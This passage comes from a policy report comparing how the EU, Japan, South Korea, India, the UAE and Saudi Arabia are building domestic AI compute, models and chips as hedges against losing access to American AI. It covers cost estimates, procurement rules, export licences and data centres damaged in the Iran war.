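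The proposal keeps a mild form of European preference. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they must give bidders credit for contributing to Europe's technology industry, such as by using European software or chips. But these criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive". They could help a European bidder win a close contest, but a much better or cheaper American offer should still win.

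### What replacement would cost

The three best-known cost estimates differ widely, mainly because they cover different things. Each comes from an organisation with a position in the debate.

The €300 billion in the Bria report is the cost of an investment programme that assumes Europe can get most of what it needs by building selectively and sharing what it has. That is too little to match the United States, because American technology companies are spending about twice as much on compute clusters in 2026 alone. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack* confirms that the foundation, which has close ties to the Bertelsmann media group, commissioned the report.

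CEPS (2025), a think tank that supported the report, defends the sum as modest compared with the American CHIPS Act, which it says deployed €280 billion on a single layer, and with Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, which it puts at €500 billion. Neither comparison works well, because only about $53 billion of the $280 billion authorised by the CHIPS and Science Act was for semiconductors, and Stargate is a private project, though President Trump announced it.

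*EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, a paper from the free-trade think tank ECIPE, estimates that closing the cloud gap through a "Buy European" mandate would cost $157 billion a year in 2030, rising to $1.2 trillion a year, or up to 6.4% of the EU's GDP, by 2050. ECIPE gets its core funding from a Swedish foundation that promotes private enterprise. The estimate assumes that Europe would build a purely European cloud industry able to compete worldwide, and it implies that spending would grow by nearly 11% a year for two decades. The GDP share looks too high, because $1.2 trillion is 6.4% of about $19 trillion, roughly the size of the EU's economy in 2023. If the economy grew by 1.5% a year until 2050, the share would be about 4.3%, still about twice what most European governments used to spend on defence.

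The largest figure, €5 trillion, comes from Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose corporate partners include Amazon and Google. Biometric Update's *EU looks to tech sovereignty with EuroStack amid trade war* reports it alongside the €300 billion figure. If it covers the same ten years, it comes to €500 billion a year, close to what the biggest American companies now spend on compute. That would make it a plausible price for duplicating the American industry, which EuroStack's supporters say they are not trying to do.

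The cost of keeping essential public services running without American help would be a more useful number for hedging, but none of the three groups estimated it. It should be far lower than their estimates, because a tax office needs a system that works, even if that system couldn't compete for American customers.

### Weaker services, trade retaliation and incumbents

ECIPE also argues that American clouds are better and cheaper, and that tens of thousands of European businesses rely on them. The fall in European providers' market share supports this, since nobody forced their customers to leave. Supporters reply that services improve with scale, so European ones will stay behind as long as public money goes elsewhere. They have a point about storage and basic computing, which several European companies sell competently. The gap is harder to close in AI services and in the hundreds of ready-made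 tools that Amazon or Microsoft offers. The proposed exemptions would protect public bodies from the worst choices, but officials who dislike switching providers could also use them to avoid it.

US retaliation could cost more than the technology. The industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, called the act discriminatory on the day it appeared. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, its spokesperson Peters (2026) warned that the act would divide the market. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair. That December his trade office named European companies it might target, including SAP and Mistral. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add about €5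 billion a year in duties. A chip restriction would be worse, because Europe's attempt to hedge against a cut-off would have caused one.

The Commission replies that its rules are non-discriminatory and open to any partner that meets them. Their "public order" threshold probably helps the EU defend them, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which binds both the EU and the US, permits exceptions to protect public order. Open Future would like to drop the threshold so that more services come under the higher levels, but that could weaken the EU's legal defence. ECFR adds that Trump attacks European digital rules anyway, and expects little change under a later president. If so, Europe would gain less from restraint than the free traders suppose, though a moderate law would still give Washington less of an excuse than a ban.

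A preference for European suppliers could also become a subsidy for companies that are already large. TelecomTV's *Europe aims for digital independence with EuroStack* lists telecoms operators and equipment vendors among the campaign's backers. In the Commission's tender, Post Telecom and Proximus are established national operators, Scaleway belongs to the telecoms group Iliad, and STACKIT belongs to one of the world's biggest retailers. Supporters answer that only established companies can run a cloud at this scale, and that smaller ones can join as partners, as CleverCloud did. The proposed act would require governments to explain how they intend to award at least 25% of public purchases of cloud services and AI systems to innovative small and medium-sized companies, but it describes that share only as an objective.

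## What are Japan and South Korea building?

Japan and South Korea already have domestic companies that run AI data centres with public funding, the kind of company the EU's gigafactory tender is trying to create. Both governments help those companies buy Nvidia chips and are also paying for national AI models. South Korea's programme began as industrial policy, but since June 2026 its officials have also defended it as a hedge against Washington. Japan spends mostly on robots and chipmaking, where it worries more about China and Taiwan than about Washington.

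Japan and South Korea had less reason than Poland to worry about their chip supply, because the Diffusion Rule would have let both import chips without limit. They were more exposed to losing access to American models.

### Japan's clouds and research machines

The best evidence that Tokyo worried about American suppliers is its decision in December 2022 to add cloud services to the list of critical products under its new economic security law, alongside antibiotics, fertiliser and semiconductors. The law lets ministries subsidise domestic supply where Japan depends too heavily on foreign suppliers, which in cloud computing meant American ones. The government's own cloud ran on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2023 the government conditionally accepted its first Japanese supplier, Sakura Internet.

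In April and May 2024, Japan's industry ministry promised six companies a total of about ¥115 billion towards AI computers, including up to ¥50.1 billion for Sakura and up to ¥42.1 billion for SoftBank. Much of this capacity is running. SoftBank said in mid-2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips in operation, and Sakura planned to have about as many by the end of 2027. The ministry's GENIAC programme also provides start-ups and universities with computing time on subsidised Japanese clouds, according to *"AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"* (심, 2026).

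The public research machines are smaller. ABCI 3.0, which a national research institute has run near Tokyo since January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, or about the same number of H100-equivalents. Japan's best-known supercomputer, Fugaku, uses Fujitsu-designed processors. Its successor, due around 2030, will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia accelerators, so it will depend more on an American designer than Fugaku does. Scientists want the chips that most AI software runs on, and the Japanese government evidently put that ahead of independence.

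### Noetra and the robots

Japan's largest AI programme aims to build a model for controlling robots. On June 30, 2026, the industry ministry chose Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, to build it. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, puts the support at up to ¥1 trillion over five years, starting with ¥387.3 billion this fiscal year. 李, in *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来*, points out that the trillion is a ceiling, because the government will review progress every year before paying more.

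No part of the main computing site is running yet. According to yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), the state will pay for about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which are to go to Sakai, near Osaka, by 2028. By Nvidia's published speeds, a Rubin chip equals roughly four to nine H100s, depending on the arithmetic precision required. Sakai would therefore have between about 110,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents, at least as many as the EU requires of a large gigafactory. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn is a likely infrastructure partner, according to Tu's *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (2026).

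Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, promised the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI, but Japan would probably pay for a robot model even if it trusted Washington completely. The draft budget that its cabinet approved in December 2025, almost six months before Washington cut off Fable 5, already contained the ¥387.3 billion under a heading that included AI for robots. The government wants about 10 million AI robots at work in 18 sectors by 2040, and the country's working-age population has been shrinking since 1995.

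SoftBank is also an odd company to lead a project meant to reduce dependence on American AI, because it has invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI, about five times the maximum state funding available to Noetra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at the launch to support the project, which is about to buy 27,500 chips from his company.

Still, Noetra could work as a hedge even if nobody designed it as one. Car factories that ran its model on machines in Sakai could keep operating through an American cut-off. Noetra would do much less for a bank that had lost its best tool for finding software flaws, which the June order took away.

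### Rapidus and the fear of losing Taiwan

The Japanese government is putting far more into Rapidus, a company that eight Japanese firms founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, which are close to the most advanced chips TSMC sells. Rapidus is building its plant in Chitose, Hokkaido. The company made its first working test transistors in July 2025 and aims to start mass production in 2027. By November 2025, the government's planned support totalled about ¥2.9 trillion, nearly three times the maximum for Noetra.

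If China blockaded Taiwan, Rapidus could still supply some advanced chips. It would offer little protection against US restrictions, because its manufacturing process comes from IBM and its plant relies on American equipment, so US export controls could cover everything it makes. China has also disrupted Japan's supplies more than the United States has. It withheld rare earths in 2010, and in January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military use.

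The plan closest to a fully Japanese supply chain is a January 2025 agreement for Preferred Networks to design AI chips, Rapidus to make them and Sakura to rent them out. This would remove the American chip designer and cloud company from the chain, leaving only the American technology inside the factory. But Rapidus first has to show that it can make such chips in quantity.

### South Korea's 260,000 chips

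At a summit in Gyeongju in October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of its chips. About 210,000 are for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, according to *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의⋯"GPU 공급 차질 無"* (안, 2026). The state is buying a little over 50,000, although politicians often talk as if it were buying all of them.

| Buyer | Number of chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
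| The state, buying directly | About 35,000 | About 21,000 "secured"; 14,000 due by early 2027 |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 | Under construction; due by 2028 |
| Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver | About 210,000 | The companies' own plans |

The figures in the first row come from *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"* (안, 2026) and are in units of Nvidia's B200, a chip equivalent to a little over two H100s. The 21,000 B200s come to nearly 50,000 H100-equivalents, twice the size of JUPITER, Europe's most powerful public machine. It is unclear how many of these "secured" chips are running. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026) reports that Choi Hyung-du, an opposition lawmaker, found in October that the government was counting contracts and orders. Chips are arriving, though, including the country's first Rubin systems (Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업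 풀스택 지원*, 2026).

The operators are Korean. For the 2026 purchase, worth about 2 trillion won, the science ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. A Korean ministry that rented this capacity would therefore have a domestic provider if Washington objected, unlike most European ministries. But the supply plan is not very independent, because the next batch would still have to come from Nvidia. When Huang resigned on November 12, the science ministry held an emergency meeting the next morning to ask Nvidia whether the chips were still coming. Nvidia said they were, and Huang was back within two weeks.

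South Korea's National AI Computing Center broke ground on August 3 at Haenam, in the far south-west. *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 'AI 수도' 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공* (한, 2026) puts its cost at 2.4 trillion won. It should have 15,000 chips by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, and Samsung SDS will offer some capacity from its existing data centre in 2027. The owner is a joint company of the government, a public investment fund and a consortium that Samsung SDS leads.

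No one bid for South Korea's data centre when the government first tendered it, in May and June 2025. The terms would have given the public side 51% of the company and required half the centre's chips to be domestic by 2030. To attract bidders, Seoul cut its stake to under 30% and dropped the chip requirement, the condition that would have done most to reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia. Samsung's consortium then bid. The EU may face a similar choice if its own tender attracts too few bidders.

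The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said at the ground-breaking that he wanted South Korea to become Asia's hub for AI infrastructure (서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*). That is an industrial ambition, as is the government's usual slogan about making the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

### The contest for a national model

In June 2025 South Korea launched a knockout competition to build a national AI model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Of the five teams that started, the ministry eliminated two in January 2026: NC AI, which had the lowest score, and Naver Cloud, whose entry contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry wanted models that Koreans had built from scratch, so at this stage the rules kept out Chinese technology as much as American. A start-up, Motif Technologies, later filled a vacant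 place.

In the second cut, on August 18, the ministry kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped Motif, even though Motif's model had the best result of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used score that combines several tests. Motif scored 47, the tenth-highest in the world and the highest for any model from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

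Motif lost because benchmarks counted for only 40 points out of 100, and the best and worst teams were just four points apart on them. Experts and users awarded the other 60, and officials said that Motif did worse on usability. Motif objected, but in October only the other three teams were still in the contest.

The weighting makes some sense for a fallback, since a model that civil servants dislike using is a poor substitute in an emergency. It makes less sense if the aim is to match frontier models. Motif, whose model was eliminated, mainly lost access to state chips. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang et al., 2026) describes that model as the best open-source model from outside China, and a Korean ministry can still install it if Motif keeps it open.

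The ministry offered the remaining teams about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026. Even if each team gets that many, it will have only about a seventh of the computing power of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3 two years earlier.

### What June changed in Seoul

A few South Korean organisations, including the state's internet security agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos in June. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reports that all of them lost it after the order later that month. The science ministry responded cautiously at first. An official said it was checking the facts and discussing a response with the Office of National Security.

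Within five weeks, on July 16, Bae told President Lee Jae Myung that the government would train its existing national models on security data and have a cybersecurity model by the end of the year (Park, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, 2026). In September the ministry gave the job to a group led by Naver Cloud, which it had eliminated from the main contest in January (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). This is the clearest case of hedging against Washington in either country, because the government is trying to replace the specific tool it lost.

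Ha Jung-woo, who runs the president's AI strategy council day to day, cited the order on Mythos 5 as the reason at his first press conference, on August 31, and warned that such controls could return at any time. "Korea needs to maintain its own capabilities to make frontier AI models," he said (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

In October the South Korean government announced a separate frontier AI project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment, to begin in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 Rubin chips and the rest on training data. The state would take shares in the project, and private companies would have to match its investment. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said the companies in the existing contest had told officials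 they could not compete at the frontier unless the country pooled its resources.

The 10,000 chips were probably already included in earlier promises. In July, *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (최, 2026) reported a plan to spend about 4 trillion won on 10,000 Rubin chips in 2027, partly for public AI services. The number, year and price are nearly identical, so adding the two plans together would probably count the same purchase twice.

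The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, which is a modest definition of "frontier" but a sensible one for a hedge. The strongest fallback is still a Chinese model, as it was in June, and relying on one has its own risks. Kan and colleagues point out that the developer of Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement, and that a lab that releases its models today may stop doing so. A Korean model that was about as good would spare South Korea from choosing between the United States and China.

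Some Korean experts doubt that the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that if the frontier project succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model and ignore the winners of the contest (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). He may well be right about which models customers will choose, but the contest's models could serve as a fallback now, while the frontier project hasn't started. The government plans to keep both projects and choose the contest's two winners in February.

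### Korean chips

South Korea can go further than Japan or Europe towards replacing Nvidia, at least for inference. Its two most important companies in this effort are Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Rebellions, backed by Samsung, SK Hynix and the government, aims to run models cheaply rather than train them (Gordon, 2026, *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government*). Samsung manufactures its chips, so they can be designed and made in Korea with Korean memory. FuriosaAI, which works with Upstage, relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips. Like Rapidus, both companies remain within reach of American export law.

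The government has begun giving these companies work. In September it said it would run civil servants' AI assistants on domestic chips and compare their speed and cost with Nvidia's, according to *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로* (한, 2026). The programme is small but well aimed, because a ministry that has already moved its software to a Korean chip could buy more of them if it could no longer get Nvidia's.

On November 9, however, Rebellions, SK Telecom and Nvidia agreed to connect Rebellions' chips to Nvidia's using Nvidia's linking technology (The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026)). Rebellions gains customers who would never have bought a system without Nvidia chips. It also risks becoming a supplier of accessories for Nvidia machines, which would be good business but would offer South Korea little protection against American unreliability.

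### How far the alliance lets them go

The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and about 55,000 in Japan, and both countries rely on its nuclear weapons to deter attack. North Korea has nuclear weapons and China is nearby, so either government could lose much more than access to an AI model in a serious quarrel with Washington. Both therefore prefer hedges that Washington will tolerate. They buy American chips, pay domestic companies to run them and avoid telling anyone to stop using American services.

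South Korea has moved in the opposite direction from Europe. Its security rules for public-sector clouds used to keep American providers out almost entirely. After years of American complaints, it created a lower security tier in 2023, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all qualified for it by the spring of 2025. In a joint statement on trade and security that November, the United States reaffirmed its commitment to defend South Korea and backed its plan for nuclear-powered submarines, and South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on digital services. A Korean version of the EU's proposed cloud law would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

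Japan appears to give investment in the United States a higher priority than Noetra, judging by the sums involved. Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister responsible for Noetra, was previously Japan's chief negotiator on American tariffs, and in that job he agreed to $550 billion of Japanese investment in the United States. That is nearly 90 times the maximum Noetra can receive.

Seoul didn't pull back even after the June order. Six weeks later, President Lee was in San Francisco with the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI while Korean companies agreed partnerships worth $950 billion with global technology firms (Yi, 2026, *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*). Lim Jong-in, a security scholar at Korea University, had recommended a similar approach two days after the cut-off. He thought replacing the leading models would be extremely difficult, and that South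 Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to stay on the list of countries Washington trusts.

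## Are India and the Gulf states hedging or tying themselves to the United States?

India is paying for a modest fallback that consists of chips Indian companies own and models Indian start-ups have trained. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are planning much larger data centres, mainly so that American companies can run American chips in them. To get those chips, the UAE agreed to give up the Chinese technology that could have been its fallback.

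India and the two Gulf states had more reason than Japan or South Korea to worry about getting chips, because the Diffusion Rule would have capped their imports. No treaty obliges the United States to defend any of the three, but the Gulf states host American forces and rely on them for protection, while India does not.

### India rents its chips by the hour

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, a little over $1 billion, and set aside about 44% of it for compute. Under the main compute scheme, the state invites private companies to offer time on their chips instead of buying its own. It approves applications from start-ups, researchers and public bodies, and pays up to 40% of the bill. Fourteen companies have won a place in the scheme, with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU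 bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). By late 2025 the providers had offered about 38,000 chips, at an average subsidised price of ₹65 an hour, or roughly 70 cents.

The number of those chips in use is harder to establish. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the 237 projects were approved for 9.3 million chip-hours. A chip running continuously provides 8,760 hours a year, so the approved time equals about 1,060 chips running for a year.

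The total probably leaves out some developers of national models. In April 2025 the government allotted Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s for six months, which would come to nearly 18 million hours. Adding those hours to the total gives the equivalent of about 3,100 chips for a year, or 8% of the number on offer. Other model developers received time too, so the real share is higher. Still, Business Standard reports that the providers will probably offer capacity to global firms, which would make sense if Indian users were leaving a lot of it idle.

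Renting chips from Indian providers is a cheap and fairly sound hedge. If Washington objected to an Indian ministry's work, a provider could keep running its Nvidia chips for years. But ministries don't own the chips. If a cut-off came while providers were renting them to foreign customers, the government would have to wait for those contracts to end or commandeer the machines. Some of the subsidised hours may also depend on an American operator, because Amazon rents out its own chips mainly through its own cloud.

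### Sarvam, Chinese models and American investors

The mission is supporting 20 proposals for national models, 12 of them large and 8 small. In a reply to Parliament reported in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw singled out Sarvam's language models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI, and the multilingual models of BharatGen, a publicly funded research group.

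*Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Sarvam trained its two models from scratch in India. Sarvam released both as open-weight models in March 2026. In its own tests, the larger one was competitive with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of similar size that OpenAI had released seven months earlier. That is a good result for a small company, but the model is well short of the frontier. An Indian bank that lost access to Fable 5 in June could not have used Sarvam's model to find software flaws nearly as well, but a state government could use it to answer citizens' questions in Tamil or Marathi.

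Sarvam has also decided to host other developers' open-weight models, including several Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, describe a debate over whether a company with preferential access to chips should build a business on foreign models. They consider the question legitimate but blame the government more, saying it picks champions without building the industry around them.

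Hosting Chinese open-weight models may be the most useful thing Sarvam does for a country worried about being cut off. The best of them are much stronger than Sarvam's own models, and once they are running on Indian machines, neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw them. But ministries may not want a Chinese model, even one running in an Indian data centre, because Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on the border in 2020 and India has since banned hundreds of Chinese apps.

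Sarvam's partners are increasingly American. On July 31, seven weeks after the June order, Sarvam agreed to work with IBM on AI for Indian government agencies and regulated companies (IANS, *IBM partners Sarvam to strengthen India's sovereign AI ecosystem*, 2026). Days later, Nvidia invested in a $75 million extension of a funding round that valued Sarvam at over $1.5 billion (Kanchwala, *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*, 2026). The Indian state may take a stake of only 1–2% in return for the subsidised compute (Free Press Journal, *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*). Nvidia's investment adds little to the risk of a cut-off, since Sarvam already needed Nvidia's chips.

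### American companies are building far more in India

In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, more than ten times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. In December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, though Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses until 2030. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani have each pledged $100 billion or more over seven to ten years, far beyond anything they have built so far.

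The Indian government is encouraging American investment. In February 2026 it joined Washington's Pax Silica partnership and proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. India could attract more investment by building faster. In the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it ranks fifth among the countries compared as a place to run a data centre. It would rank second, ahead of the United States, if Indian projects started operating a year sooner.

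A Google data centre in Visakhapatnam would have the same weakness as a Microsoft one in Frankfurt, because the operator must obey American orders. India saw the risk when Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy's accounts. India can reasonably welcome Google and still keep a fallback, provided that its police, tax offices and hospitals have tested their software on Indian-run machines before any cutoff. The IndiaAI Mission has the chips for that but gives them mainly to start-ups and researchers, so it looks more like industrial policy than an emergency reserve.

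### What the Gulf states agreed to

The Gulf agreements date from President Trump's visit in May 2025. On May 15 in Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres, which would be the largest outside the United States. To qualify for EU support, a large AI gigafactory needs at least 0.15 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and run it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

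The department's announcement describes the compute as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". An Emirati ministry could buy services from those companies, but the UAE could not freely decide who uses the chips. The UAE also promised strict measures against diversion and stronger checks on customers' identities. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres through OpenAI's Stargate programme.

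The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 (2025) says it is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the cluster could connect every UAE government agency to the world's most advanced models. Those models would be American and hosted, and Washington can cut off hosted models faster than anything else.

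Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company, the same week. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund, worth about $900 billion, set it up, and the state oil company Aramco has a 49% stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain hopes to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia mainly want a new export to replace oil. Peng Xiao, chief executive of the UAE's G42, has presented AI services as a possible export business (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). The Saudi developer DataVolt plans to sell computing abroad from Neom, the new city on the Red Sea (Martin, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, 2026). To sell computing to the world, both countries need the best chips and famous tenants, which currently come from the United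 States.

### Licences, and the price of keeping them

American companies have needed a licence since 2023 to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. G42 and Humain waited until November 2025, six months after the May agreements, for approval to buy chips. Each can now buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Counting each GB300 as one chip, that is nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents per company, enough for one EU gigafactory but less than 5% of the number planned for Stargate UAE.

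The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not list. BIS was still discussing these requirements with the two companies when it announced the approvals, and it said it would monitor compliance continuously. The US government could therefore stop later shipments if it was dissatisfied with what it found.

The UAE has since obtained better terms. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* that the United States recently moved the UAE into "A:5", a group of favoured countries in the export rules that already included most of NATO, Japan and India. G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence, but only until 2027 unless it changes its structure. Its executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority of the company to American investors.

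Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, a Washington consultancy, told Hancock that Gulf companies "keep this valuable access" by taking outside capital and possibly accepting an American majority. Saudi Arabia does not have A:5 status, and he thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. If Soliman is right, the UAE may have to give up control of its national AI company to keep it supplied. The EU's gigafactory tender, by contrast, requires Europeans to control the lead company.

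### What is running now

| Programme | Who owns the chips | Who uses them | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Private providers | Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies | About 38,000 chips on offer, with far fewer apparently in use |
| Stargate UAE | Probably G42 | OpenAI | Under construction; first 200 megawatts due by the end of the year |
| Humain | Humain and its partners | Saudi ministries and companies now; American companies at several planned sites | 1.1 megawatts of Nvidia chips and some AMD systems |

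In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus should be operating before the end of the year. In August, Epoch AI examined satellite images and found two partly built buildings and no working compute. G42 still expected in late October that the first phase would be operating by the end of the year, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the site as under construction on November 18. It projects that the cluster will reach one gigawatt in early 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents. That would be more than three times the combined minimum for the EU's seven gigafactories, and about twice what Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates for OpenAI's main site in Texas today.

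Humain is much further behind. It had planned to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam by the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 megawatts each (RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*). In September its Nvidia cloud had 1.1 megawatts (Ismail's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026)). A later Humain plan allows for about 27,000 chips in 84 megawatts (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)), and at that ratio 1.1 megawatts would run about 350 chips. AMD (2026) says Humain's customers are also using AMD chips in Saudi Arabia.

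Part of the delay was outside Humain's control. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in August 2025 that buying the chips depended on American approval (Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025)). The approval took another three months. Electricity is also a constraint. In November 2026 Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million. The smaller loan finances chips that use 25 megawatts, and the larger finances grid connections that could eventually supply one gigawatt.

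The little computing that Humain already runs is closer to a hedge than most of what it plans. The Saudi commerce ministry uses the cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, and a Saudi company operates the machines inside the kingdom. But 50 of the 84 megawatts in the October plan are for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Humain has also agreed to build a site of at least 500 megawatts with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*).

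### The war with Iran

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Hancock describes this as the first time military attacks directly targeted and disrupted a big American technology company's data centres. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions, and its services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September.

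In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

The attacks revealed a danger that governments planning for an American cut-off had mostly ignored. Amazon's customers lost service because they were within range of a war that Washington had helped start, and an American company's building was an attractive target. Amazon had not withdrawn any service or obeyed an order to do so. Sovereignty rules could have made the disruption worse, because a ministry required to keep its data inside the country could not move it abroad as Amazon's other customers did.

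Six people told Reuters that UAE officials were revising the plan, and four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive military data, sites inside mountains. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some extra protection. A dispersed network would be harder to destroy and would still serve users well, but it would be worse for training one very large model. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the specifics. Humain also says it is on schedule.

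Delay is expensive because chips lose value quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life. They rank the UAE and the United States as the two best places to build, mainly because big projects move fastest there, but the UAE would fall to fourth if the war delayed its projects by a year and a half. American companies have not abandoned the UAE. OpenAI signed new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies in the autumn, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

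### Diversion, China and authoritarian hosts

Many in Washington opposed these deals before the war, chiefly because they feared that China would get the chips. David Sacks, who helped negotiate the deals for the White House, argued in June 2025 that server racks weigh two tons and that inspectors can simply count them. He was largely right about smuggling from a few huge sites with American partners, but counting racks does not reveal who uses them over the internet. The UAE's promise to check customers' identities addresses that problem, and BIS takes the problem seriously, judging by its November 2026 rule on remote access.

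In December 2023 G42's Peng Xiao told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The next month Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 because of its links to Huawei and other Chinese firms. G42 denied the allegations. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company that April (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*).

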